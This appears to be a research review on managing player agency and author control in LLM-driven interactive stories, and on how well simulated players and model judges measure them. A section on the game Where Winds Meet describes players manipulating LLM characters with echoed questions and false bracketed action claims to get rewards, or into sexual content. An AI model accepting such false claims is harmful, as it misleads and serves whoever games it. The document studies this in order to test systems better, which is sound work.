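Operations open to the player are actions, and those that only the manager can trigger are events. A session is then a path from one set of facts to the next, so the same four measures apply to any manager:

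- acceptance rate = proposals accepted ÷ proposals made
- event rate = events ÷ all actions and events
- share of required points = required story points reached ÷ required story points in the plan
- completion rate = sessions that reach a planned ending ÷ all sessions

The acceptance rate stands for the player's agency and the event rate for the manager's control. The share of required points measures how much of the creator's plan survives, and the completion rate measures how well the manager avoids dead ends. To apply these measures to a language model that narrates straight from the transcript, someone would first have to reconstruct the list of facts.

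Suppose a session lasts ten turns and the plan has three required points. The player proposes something on eight turns and waits on two. The manager accepts five proposals, replaces the other three with events, and adds events on the two turns when the player waits. The session reaches two of the three required points.

- acceptance rate = 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625
- event rate = 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5
- share of required points = 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67

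Now suppose the player makes only five proposals and waits on the other five turns. If the manager accepts all five proposals, the acceptance rate rises to 1, but the event rate is still 0.5. So an event doesn't always replace a player's choice, even when only one thing can happen per turn.

### Three managers for one fairy tale

In their first study, Clerc and colleagues ran 100 simulated sessions with each of three managers, using GPT-5 mini as the player. The player was the hunter in a version of *Little Red Riding Hood* that ends when the grandmother has her cake. In the one required plot point, the wolf swallows Little Red Riding Hood or her grandmother, and the hunter rescues the victim by killing the wolf while she is still inside. A hunter who kills the wolf too early skips this point.

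The open manager looks for a prepared action that matches the player's proposal and creates a new one if none does. The scripted manager allows only prepared actions, and if the proposal matches none of them, it picks something else to happen. The guarded manager works like the scripted one, but it also checks where an action would lead and blocks any that would leave the story stuck.

| | Open | Scripted | Guarded |
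|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Event rate | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Share of required points | 0.42 | 0.61 | Not reported |
| Completion rate | 0.41 | 0.88 | Not reported |

Clerc and colleagues left out the last two figures for the guarded manager because its design forces them to the maximum.

The open and scripted managers fit the trade-off. The open manager accepted more than four times as large a share of proposals as the scripted one but completed fewer than half as many stories. Some of that loss may come from the quality of the new actions, though. The open manager has a language model write each new action's requirements and effects during play, and a badly written effect could prevent the completion of a story that could otherwise have finished.

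A story can also finish without following the plan. The scripted manager finished 88% of its sessions but reached the required point in only 61%, so at least 27% of its sessions ended with the cake delivered but without the planned rescue.

The guarded manager doesn't fit the trade-off, because it had a much higher event rate than the scripted one and also accepted more proposals, even though in any given situation it can't accept more than the scripted one would. The difference probably comes from the situations its players ended up in. If the guarded manager keeps the wolf alive until the wolf has swallowed the grandmother, the obvious proposal is to kill the wolf, which is in the script. A player who has already killed the wolf has less to do and may propose actions nobody prepared. This explanation is a guess, since Clerc and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

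The event rate also misses part of what the scripted manager did. A manager can replace the player's proposal with a different action by the player's own character, which doesn't count as an event. With the scripted manager, actions by the player's character made up 52% of everything that happened, but by the study's definitions, actions the player proposed can have made up at most 11%. The manager therefore chose the character's action in at least 41% of steps. If those steps count as control, the scripted manager decided at least 89% of what happened and the guarded one at least 83%. It is then unclear whether the guarded manager had more control, and the apparent exception to the trade-off may come from how the study measured control.

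### Repairing dead ends

*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, by the same researchers, uses the same fairy tale and 100 sessions per manager, but lets the simulated player type freely. All three managers can turn a typed line into a new action, and they carry out an action only if its requirements are met.

The open manager handles one operation per turn. It sometimes ignores the player's line and triggers a random event instead, and it also triggers one when the player does nothing.

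The repairing manager behaves identically until it reaches a dead end, where no existing action or event is possible. It then uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tests many possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones:

1. A language model suggests several events that could plausibly come next.
2. The software adds one of them to a copy of the story world and plays random continuations from there.
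3. The event earns 1 if any continuation reaches the ending and 0 if none does.
4. After many rounds, the manager carries out the most promising sequence in the real story.

To decide which event to explore further, the search gives each one a score:

score = successes ÷ visits + c × √(ln(total visits) ÷ visits)

The first part is the event's success rate so far. The second part is larger for events the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. Suppose the hunter has killed the wolf too soon. The search has tried a second wolf ten times with six successes, and a storm twice with one success. With c set to 1, the second wolf scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10 and the storm scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61. The search tries the storm next, because two attempts are too few to rule it out.

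In the third arrangement, the characters are autonomous. After the player's turn, each character acts once, in random order. A language model given that character's personality and goals triggers an existing event, proposes a new one or waits.

In the table below, agency is the acceptance rate. Each of the other scores combines two measures. Control adds the share of proposals that an event overrode, author intent adds the share of steps that came from the creator's design, and robustness adds the share of turns whose chosen operation could be carried out.

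| | Open | Repairing | Autonomous characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Control | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Author intent | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Robustness | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The trade-off is clearest with repair, which raised the completion rate from 0.52 to 0.80 but cut agency from 0.44 to 0.27. However, the manager takes over only when the story is stuck, so the player loses turns in which there was little left to do. If every proposal a stuck player made succeeded, the acceptance rate would be perfect even though the story never advanced.

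Repair didn't detectably bring back more of the creator's plan. The difference between 0.47 and 0.44 is well within chance. The search gives credit only for reaching the ending, so it can skip the required points on the way. A creator could change that by also giving credit for each point. The newly written repair events also automatically lower the author intent score, which may hide a small gain.

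### Activity is not the same as steering

The autonomous characters scored highest for both agency and control, although the researchers had predicted that they would restrict the player. The characters' events were in addition to the player's actions. In the ten-turn example, adding one character event after every turn would raise the event rate from 5 in 10 to 15 in 20, or 0.75, and leave the acceptance rate at 0.625. The second step of the argument for a trade-off therefore doesn't always hold.

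However, the autonomous characters may not be the reason for the higher agency score. The open manager sometimes overrides the player with a random event, and the researchers turned this feature off in the version with autonomous characters. Turning it off should raise the acceptance rate by itself. A fairer comparison would have it off in both versions.

A bigger problem with the word "control" is that the characters, though very active, followed their own goals and almost entirely abandoned the creator's design, with an author intent score of 0.04. The scoring is strict, since any newly written event counts as a departure even if it suits the story, but a creator would hardly call this story controlled.

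The control score measures how much the system does, regardless of the effect on the plan. A rain shower counts as much as a wolf returning from the dead, and an event that gives the player a new opportunity counts as much as one that closes off her only route. The score would be more useful to a creator if it separately counted events that replaced a player's choice and events that brought the next required point closer.

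The researchers acknowledge that the acceptance rate has a similar weakness. It counts picking a flower and killing the wolf equally, regardless of whether either changes the story.

### How free people feel

Fisher and colleagues asked students who played *The Crown*, their game about a stolen crown, in pairs how much agency they felt. Twenty-five students took part, and 30 sessions produced ratings. The game master played the other characters and decided when the adventurer could act and whether attacks and contested thefts succeeded. The partners could communicate only through their actions in the game.

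During play, both students rated two statements from 1 to 5. The statement that every action in the story was important and well integrated measured structure, and "I feel free to make meaningful choices that will influence this story" measured agency.

The two ratings rose and fell together. For players' final ratings, the rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 means both ratings put the sessions in the same order. It was 0.86 for game masters and nearly as high for ratings during play.

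Clerc and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to treat freedom and control as opposites. But the students rated how coherent the story was, and a story can be coherent because the player is directing it. The game masters also had no written plan to follow. The two partners' agency ratings come closest to testing control. If a powerful game master made the player feel less free, players should have given low agency ratings when game masters gave high ones. The correlation was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero.

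The correlation between structure and agency ratings may partly reflect general enjoyment. In *Structure, Agency, and Intent*, Siler and Ware ran a smaller version of the exercise in 2024 with 18 students and found correlations of 0.72 for players and 0.83 for game masters. Many students gave structure and agency identical star ratings, and Siler and Ware suspected that some were rating the session as a whole. The later study replaced the stars with levels of agreement, which may have helped, but a student who enjoyed the story could still have agreed with both statements.

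The 2024 study also tested the trade-off more directly. For each session, Siler and Ware divided the number of times the game master made a player's action fail by the number of times it could have done so. Sessions with higher refusal rates tended to have higher agency ratings, with a correlation of 0.44, the opposite of what we'd expect if refusals made players feel less free. The correlation wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, so it doesn't show that refusals help, but it makes it unlikely that they did much harm in this game. Felt agency was also almost unrelated to the share of actions taken by the player, with a correlation of 0.06.

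In individual sessions, Fisher and colleagues found that players' sense of agency tended to drop when the game master refused an action or locked up the adventurer, but it often recovered quickly once they had another way forward. It also fell in two sessions where players' actions were ignored or undone. Expectations seemed to matter too. Players who unknowingly drank a poisoned potion felt less free, but players who ate poisoned food did not. One player who was allowed only a single move, from one place to another, still reported a positive sense of agency.

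Researchers also ask about agency in different ways. *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026) includes a questionnaire on whether players can express their intentions to characters without heavy restrictions, and whether interacting this way gives them a lot of freedom. A player could agree with both statements even if the story never changed. Fisher and colleagues asked about influence on the story, so a high score on one questionnaire doesn't imply a high score on the other.

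### When a plan pulls players back

An earlier study, *Evaluating Planning-Based Experience Managers for Agency and Fun in Text-Based Interactive Narrative* (Ramirez, Bulitko and Spetch, 2013), tested a plot-repairing manager with human players, also using *Little Red Riding Hood*. It compared two versions in which players chose from options on the screen. In one, they could only change the order of events. In the other, they could break the plot at up to three points, for example by killing the wolf early, and the system repaired it, perhaps by having a fairy bring the wolf back to life.

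Among 81 players, those with the repaired story reported significantly more agency and more fun than those with a nearly fixed one. A manager that keeps restoring the plot can therefore leave players feeling freer than a plot they can't break, but this comparison doesn't show that repair feels as free as having no plan. In follow-up studies, matching each repair to the player's style of play didn't reliably increase felt agency.

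Some players noticed the repairs and disliked them. One wrote that returning to the familiar story "made me feel like my input in what happened next didn't matter". Ramirez and colleagues call this the pull-back effect. It also appears in a study by Sun and colleagues, whose players rated the more structured system slightly lower for agency. One complained that "no matter what I picked the story always returned to the same ending".

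Another of their players shows why accepting everything doesn't solve the problem. In the less structured version, this player killed an enemy and then typed that the enemy was only injured, and the companion Ifan believed it. Measured by acceptance rate, this would be a success for the player, but the player described it as an inconsistency. In the structured version, the same player confessed affection to the Red Prince, another character, who adapted to it, and the player took this as proof that "my input matters".

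Acknowledging a player's choice may be enough to preserve some of the feeling of freedom, even if the plot doesn't change. For *Achieving the Illusion of Agency*, Fendt, Harrison and colleagues wrote a short monster-slaying adventure with six decisions. One version had real branches. Another followed a single path but described the result of each choice, so a player who picked the crossbow read about oiling its gears. A third also followed a single path but gave the same brief reply whatever the player chose ("You grab your weapon and head out").

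The branching story scored significantly higher than the single path with descriptions on only one of five questions about agency, which asked whether the story would have been different with other choices. On that question, the players who read descriptions were being misled. But failing to find a difference on the other four questions among about 100 people doesn't show that the two versions felt the same. The single path with descriptions also beat the one with brief replies on only one question, so the descriptions can't explain much of the similarity. The groups weren't fully comparable either. Much of the branching group came from an earlier phase of the study, before random assignment began, and 32 of its 52 members were women, compared with seven of 54 in the group that read descriptions.

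Players can also feel powerless because the system misunderstands them. Most of the nine players in the study by Berlaimont and colleagues said that their choices had only a slight impact. The researchers blame a conflict between keeping the story coherent and adapting it to the player. But most players also said that the game master often failed to understand the intentions behind their actions. If a system misreads a player's plan to betray the crew, it can't build on that plan, even if its rules give the player a lot of freedom.

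*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) supports this explanation. It compared ChatRPG v2, the version before the one with a written adventure, with the simpler v1. When one player wanted to betray a pirate crew and keep all the treasure, v2 could interpret and act on the scheme, while v1 relied on explicit instructions. Average autonomy was higher in v2 (2.67 versus 2.17), but with 12 players the difference wasn't statistically significant. One player felt "in control" in v2 and sensed guard rails in v1. Another felt guided by the game master in v2 but felt they were doing the guiding in v1. Since players described v2 in both ways, being guided and feeling in control may be compatible.

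### What would reconcile the findings

The simulations and the studies of people mostly measure different things. The simulations count how often a manager acts and how often it accepts a proposal, but people seem to care more about whether what they tried made a difference. Fisher and colleagues define agency as what players have when the system supports the actions they want to take. A manager can therefore increase agency by allowing more actions or by leading players to want something that is already possible.

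Suppose the adventurer in *The Crown* tries to steal the guard's sword and the game master makes the attempt fail. In one version, nothing else happens. In another, the guard arrests the adventurer, and an alchemist who dislikes the guard frees her and offers her poison. The acceptance rate is zero in both versions, but the event rate is higher in the second. The second version also gives the player an enemy, an ally and a new plan because of what she tried to do, yet according to the argument for a trade-off, it should feel no freer than the first.

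If this is right, control reduces the player's sense of agency mainly when it erases what they did. The plan can still require the crown to reach the palace, as long as the guard remembers the attempted theft and the alchemist remains an ally. The pull-back effect would come from repairs that restore the original plot and leave no trace of the player's action.

Even careful repairs probably leave players with less freedom. Players gave ChatRPG v3 lower ratings for autonomy once it had a written adventure to follow, and some players found SNAP restrictive. A player who wants an ending the plan rules out will eventually notice that she can't reach it, however well the story accounts for her attempts.

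An experiment could test this explanation by splitting players into two equal groups, giving both the same story, and refusing the same share of their actions. In the first group, each refusal would change something that later scenes take up. In the second, the story would continue as if the attempt had never happened. The first group should feel freer if freedom depends on whether players' attempts matter, even though its manager would have to trigger more events. If freedom depends instead on how often players get their way, both groups should feel equally free.

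## Whether simulated players and model judges can measure control

Experiments with people take time and money, so researchers often have one language model play the story and another judge it. Bang and colleagues tested SNAP both with models and with people, and the results conflict on linearity, the measure closest to control. Linearity is the ability to keep the story's direction after the player strays from it. Plain GPT-4o scored slightly higher than SNAP with simulated players and a model judge (4.910 versus 4.783 out of 5), but much lower with 23 students (3.261 versus 4.391).

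GPT-4o judged the automatic test, which covered 13 plots. The live test used only one of these, the pizza delivery, and the table therefore shows that plot's automatic scores separately. Each student played it with both SNAP and plain GPT-4o, in an order that varied between students. Each cell gives SNAP's score first and plain GPT-4o's second.

| Measure | Simulated players, 13 stories | Simulated players, pizza story | Students, pizza story |
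|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 4.510, 3.819 | 4.296, 3.763 | 3.913, 2.478 |
| Non-redundancy | 3.800, 3.171 | 3.763, 3.504 | 4.087, 2.478 |
| Information appropriateness | 3.378, 2.496 | 3.333, 2.533 | 4.043, 2.826 |
| Linearity | 4.783, 4.910 | 4.679, 4.892 | 4.391, 3.261 |

SNAP did better on the first three measures in both tests, but by a much wider margin in the students' ratings. All four differences in those ratings were statistically significant. Students praised SNAP's pace and lack of repetition, and complained that plain GPT-4o got stuck on the same statements. But one comment about SNAP was "Sometimes felt restrictive, less freedom to explore".

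### Why SNAP's two tests disagree

Bang and colleagues attribute the conflict to the players. In the automatic test, two cooperative characters rarely leave the story, so SNAP has little chance to bring anyone back and its extra machinery seems unnecessary. Students did go off-topic, and SNAP's plans and cells then proved useful.

NCP-Bench, the film test, makes this plausible, because the same narrator lasted about twice as long with a cooperative player as with a difficult one. The linearity scores near the ceiling also fit. Plain GPT-4o averaged at least 4.84 in every story, which a judge might give if almost nothing went off course. Those scores left SNAP almost no room to show an advantage.

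But a ceiling only narrows the gap between scores, and plain GPT-4o scored higher in all 13 stories. If the versions were equally good, one of them would lead in all 13 only about once in 4,000 tries. Something about SNAP must have lowered its scores a little. The breaks between cells are one possible cause, since the version without cells scored slightly higher.

The raters changed along with the players. A student who has just tried to talk about taxis knows whether Squidward dealt with it, while GPT-4o had to judge from the text. Students may also have let one impression affect all their ratings. Someone irritated by a character who repeats himself could easily mark him down for linearity too. One complaint about plain GPT-4o, that it started too late in the story, has nothing to do with diversions, and a better opening prompt might have fixed it.

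Bang and colleagues could separate these explanations with little extra work by having the GPT-4o judge rate the students' transcripts. If the judge also preferred SNAP on linearity, the change of players would explain the reversal. If it still preferred plain GPT-4o, the change of raters would be the more likely cause.

The choice of story doesn't explain the reversal, because the automatic test favoured plain GPT-4o in the pizza story too. But the live test used only that story, so it can't show how well SNAP handles real players in the other 12. The students also didn't rate freedom or enjoyment. A smooth, well-timed story can score well on all four measures even if it gives players very little to decide. The comment about restriction suggests that SNAP's control had a drawback, but nobody measured how large it was.

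### How simulated users differ from real ones

The best evidence on simulated users comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people carried out 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. Each person followed written instructions to play a customer chatting with an AI agent. Then 31 simulated users did the same tasks with the same agent.

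Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulators tended to give complete details at once, whereas a real customer might say only that she needs help with a return. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and brief in 1%, compared with 15.3% and 29% for people. Real customers also accused the agent of being ridiculous, while simulators tended to suggest another approach.

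A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues found that general ability predicted realism reliably only within the GPT family. When they told GPT-5-mini how real users behave, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall realism fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. People compared with other people score 92.7 on the same index.

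*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent bias. The study used retail tasks from the same benchmark and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. On moderately difficult tasks, where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, its success rate with Americans was only 39%. On the hardest tasks, which it had failed every time with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans.

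Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers sorted them. They used the results of five simulated runs, so a task that failed all five partly through bad luck would probably do better in any new test. The same effect can't explain the drop on moderate tasks, but with only three tasks at each level, a few unusual ones could have a large effect.

The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were also less reliable for the second group. A creator who tests a story only with a simulated player could similarly miss problems that depend on how people write.

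### How people react when a model disagrees

A character who keeps to the plan sometimes has to contradict the player, as Squidward does about the truck. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) used logs of ordinary conversations with AI assistants to study how people respond. Huang selected 1,777 replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs, and compared the real user's next message with a simulated one.

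Real users pushed back after 20.5% of the assistant's challenges and 8.2% of its endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time after either. It seemed to react mostly to whether the assistant was right. When a user argued that nothing is ever seen to fall into a black hole and the assistant agreed, the simulator, playing that user, argued against the user's own claim.

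That habit would be particularly awkward in a story, where the creator alone decides whether the truck stopped. A simulated SpongeBob might accept Squidward's correction at once or dispute it for reasons no player would think of, and the creator would learn little about real players from either reaction.

In a smaller test, another simulator, Claude Opus 5.5, distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as people did, but it pushed back roughly twice as often as they did, after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. The exact figures also depend on which model labelled the messages. Labels from one of two alternative judges showed almost no difference between GPT-6 Luna and real users in sensitivity to disagreement.

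Simulated users can therefore be too agreeable in one setting and too argumentative in another, so there is no simple correction for "cooperativeness". The study also found that simulators never changed the subject, while real users did so in 6–10% of replies. Huang thinks the prompt probably caused this. The omission is serious for a test of control, because changing the subject is one of the main ways players leave a plan.

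### Simulating the player of a role-play

These three studies didn't involve stories. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which studied open-ended role-play with language-model characters. Five volunteers typed 5,133 messages and rated their satisfaction turn by turn. The researchers then trained a separate simulator on each person's conversations.

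To test realism, researchers gave a model judge a real conversation and asked it to pick the human's next message from two candidates. A perfect imitation would fool the judge half the time.

| Simulator | How often it fooled the judge |
|---|---|
| Prompted to play the user | 18.0% |
| Prompted, with a profile of the user | 24.2% |
| Trained on that user's conversations | 56.1% |

Training appears to help a great deal, although the prompted and trained simulators used different underlying models, which may explain some of the difference. Training also used about 1,000 messages from each person. A creator with a new story has no such records, so a first test would more realistically use prompted simulators.

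*Time to Talk* (2025) offers similar evidence from Mafia, a party game about finding hidden killers. A language model playing with people sent about as many messages as a human player, but its messages were longer, and a simple statistical classifier could easily tell them from the human ones.

A simulated player needs to do more than sound human. The conversations in the role-play study were open-ended, with no planned event to reach, so a simulator could copy a player's style perfectly there without showing what that player would do when faced with a locked door in the story. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* reasonably describes simulated sessions as only an approximation of human behaviour, but one that gives designers quick feedback before an expensive user study.

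### How far to trust a model judge

Zhou and colleagues also had models rate the service conversations that people had rated. On a scale with only a few options, GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed more than a full point higher than people did. Its ratings were also 0.83 points higher on whether the customer would use the agent again, but slightly lower on whether the agent had completed the task. Of these last two questions, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on whether the customer would return, which is closer to enjoyment than to adherence and depends more on having taken part in the conversation.

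A generous judge can still be useful for comparing systems if it is equally generous to all of them. NARRA-Gym, the environment that puts pressure on slow scenes, provides a test of this. Huang, Ma and colleagues had nine models run stories for eight simulated people, such as an exhausted new mother and a composer who couldn't finish a piece. Three model judges scored every session from 1 to 5. The judges' average scores ranged from 1.97 for GPT-5.4-mini to 3.58 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 3.22.

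Twelve people then played stories based on their own experiences and gave 80 ratings, without knowing which model they were using. The human players and the combined model judges both ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and Claude Opus 4.6 second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the judges, so the human ranking suggests that it didn't come first just because it rated its own output.

People and the judges ranked the models differently below the top two. People liked Qwen3.5, Doubao Seed 2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more than the judges did, and GLM-5.1 less. The judges also disagreed with one another here, and one placed GPT-5.4 above Opus. Some of these differences may be chance, because the 80 ratings covered nine models, or only about nine ratings each. People and judges also based their main rankings on different sessions.

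People and model judges differed most on the experience of playing, especially whether someone would want to use the system again, and less on relevance and coherence. Huang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a twist can mean more to a player who helped bring it about than to a judge reading the transcript. None of their 11 measures covers whether a creator's planned events happened, because the models invented the stories themselves.

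Zhu and colleagues found a weaker link between model judges and people when they compared replies within the same conversation. They took pairs of replies that the user had rated differently and checked whether a judge ranked them in the same order. With general criteria for good role-play, the judge matched the user's order 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the judge had criteria drawn from that user's earlier ratings and could also see the user's next message, it matched 61.3% of the time.

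Ordering two replies from one conversation is harder than spotting a clearly better system, so this result is consistent with the agreement on the top two models. But it suggests that small differences in a judge's scores are weak evidence of what a particular player enjoyed. Four different models also came out ahead under the five volunteers' simulators and criteria, and averaging the scores would hide that disagreement.

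Live and automatic tests of the same game can easily measure different things. In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025) asked ten people to question suspects aloud in a detective game, under tightly and loosely written prompts, and found no reliable difference in the players' experience. They then redesigned the tight prompt and tested it with a model judge, which rated the interviewer as more stable but the suspects as less believable under the new version.

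The players never played the redesigned version, so we can't conclude that they missed an effect the judge detected. A test with ten players could also easily miss a moderate difference. The survey by Luo and colleagues warns against treating the judge's results as effects on players' experience.

### What players did in a released game

Players outside a laboratory have reasons to misbehave that few tests reproduce. In *Where Winds Meet*, an online martial-arts game by the Chinese developer Everstone Studio, some minor characters run on a language model and answer whatever players type or say. The game's international version came out in November 2025 and reached 15 million players, according to The World of Chinese.

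These characters can set small tasks, such as finding a treasure chest, and a satisfied character becomes friendly and sends gifts. PCGamesN reports two ways players got the gifts without doing the tasks. One was to repeat the end of each of the character's lines as a question ("The buried treasure chest?") until the character thanked them and ended the conversation. The other was to copy the characters' habit of writing actions in brackets. If a player wrote this way that she had done what the character wanted, the character treated the claim as true. GamesRadar+'s *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests* describes the same two tricks.

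Other players had no practical aim. One told a character called Zhao Dali that she was pregnant with his child, demanded child support and later said the child had died. He went along with it. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* also describes a player who asked him for a recipe with ketchup and potatoes. He suggested frying the potatoes, but pointed out that tomatoes weren't known in China during the Song dynasty, when the conversation takes place. In Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways To Screw* (2025), a player talks a character into a sex scene, partly by adding sound effects in brackets.

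The ketchup answer is a good redirection, because Zhao Dali helps with the question but stays in his own century. He did not redirect the conversation about the invented child, perhaps because a pregnancy is possible in the Song dynasty. A filter for modern words would flag the mention of ketchup but not the invented child.

These reports rely on screenshots and Reddit posts in which players share their funniest conversations. They prove that the tricks worked for some people but not how common they were, and they concern side tasks, not the main plot. Still, they show that real players may want a reward more than a good story, and that once one player finds a trick, thousands of others can read about it. A simulated player is unlikely to reproduce either of these unless someone asks for it.

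### A test with scripted diversions and live players

A better test could use simulated players for repeated runs and real players for anything that requires a human. Suppose a creator wants to compare two systems that use the same language model. One puts the whole plan in the prompt, and the other gives the model only the current scene and a plan for it. The story should be new to the model. The locked-study story would work, with 12 required events and a list of secrets that must stay hidden until set points.

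In the first stage, a simulated player follows the story except at fixed points, where the software inserts a prewritten line. By then, the narrator has mentioned the caretaker.

| Diversion | Scripted line | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated remark | "Did you watch the match last night?" | The next planned event hasn't happened eight turns later |
| Question about a later event | "What does the letter say?" | The reply reveals what it says |
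| Attempt to skip ahead | "I kick down the door and read the letter." | She reads it without the caretaker's help |
| False claim | "(takes the study key from her pocket and unlocks the door)" | The door opens |
| Sensible unplanned action | "I'll ring a locksmith." | The reply ignores the idea or gives no reason against it |
| Echo | "The caretaker?" | The system counts the caretaker's help as given |

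This stage needs 240 sessions, with each line tested in 20 separate sessions per system. The system under test should write every earlier reply in the session itself, because pasting a diversion into a transcript it didn't write would partly test the transcript. Zhu and colleagues found that when models continued a prepared conversation, a well-written history raised their scores by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and a poor one lowered them by about 0.13.

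The second stage uses 48 live players and adds a second story of similar length and difficulty. Each person plays a different story with each system, so nobody knows the ending in advance. The order and the pairing of stories with systems vary between players, and no player sees the plan. Half the players receive a private aim, such as getting the reward with as little work as possible, which produces enough diversions to study without revealing where the story should go. The others play as they like. Their sessions show how often people stray on their own, and their lines can replace the scripted ones in the next round.

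Three scores then describe each session:

- adherence = longest run of required events in the planned order ÷ all required events
- responsiveness = off-plan turns whose reply acknowledges the player and gives an outcome ÷ all off-plan turns
- felt agency = the player's average agreement with statements such as "What I tried made a difference later", from 1 to 7

The longest run may skip events. If the session contains events 1 to 8, then 10, 9 and 11, and never reaches 12, the longest run in the right order has ten events, and adherence is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. The creator should count premature disclosures separately, because a character can reveal the ending early even when every event happens in order.

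Averaging the three scores could make opposite failures look the same. A narrator who recited the plot and ignored the player could score 1 for adherence and 0 for responsiveness, while one who accepted the player's every claim might score the reverse. Enjoyment also needs its own question. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which 130 people played a game with either free typing or preset options. Free typing increased players' sense of autonomy, but it also took more mental effort and lowered their ratings for usability and trust. Overall enjoyment didn't differ significantly.

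Forty-eight players are enough to find a fairly large difference. If the gap between a player's two felt-agency ratings typically varies by about 1.2 points from person to person, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about half a point:

detectable difference = 2.8 × 1.2 ÷ √48 ≈ 0.49

A model judge can mark events, disclosures and acknowledgements because these are narrow questions about the text. Only the players can report how much agency they felt. Two people who don't know which system produced a transcript should check the judge's work, including the replies it passed, since any errors it missed would be there.

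Suppose the judge flags 100 replies as errors and passes 900. The human checkers read all 100 flagged replies and agree with 90. They also read 100 of the passed replies, chosen at random, and find five errors, which implies about 45 in all 900. The judge therefore caught 90 of roughly 135 errors, or two-thirds. The creator should calculate this share for each system separately, because a judge that misses more errors in one system's replies would make that system look better.

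The creator can then check whether the same system does better on adherence and responsiveness in both the scripted stage and the live one. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar check for service agents, in which people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the two stages' results agree, the creator can test small prompt changes with the scripted stage alone. If they disagree, as the results of SNAP's two tests did, the live transcripts should show which diversions the script left out.
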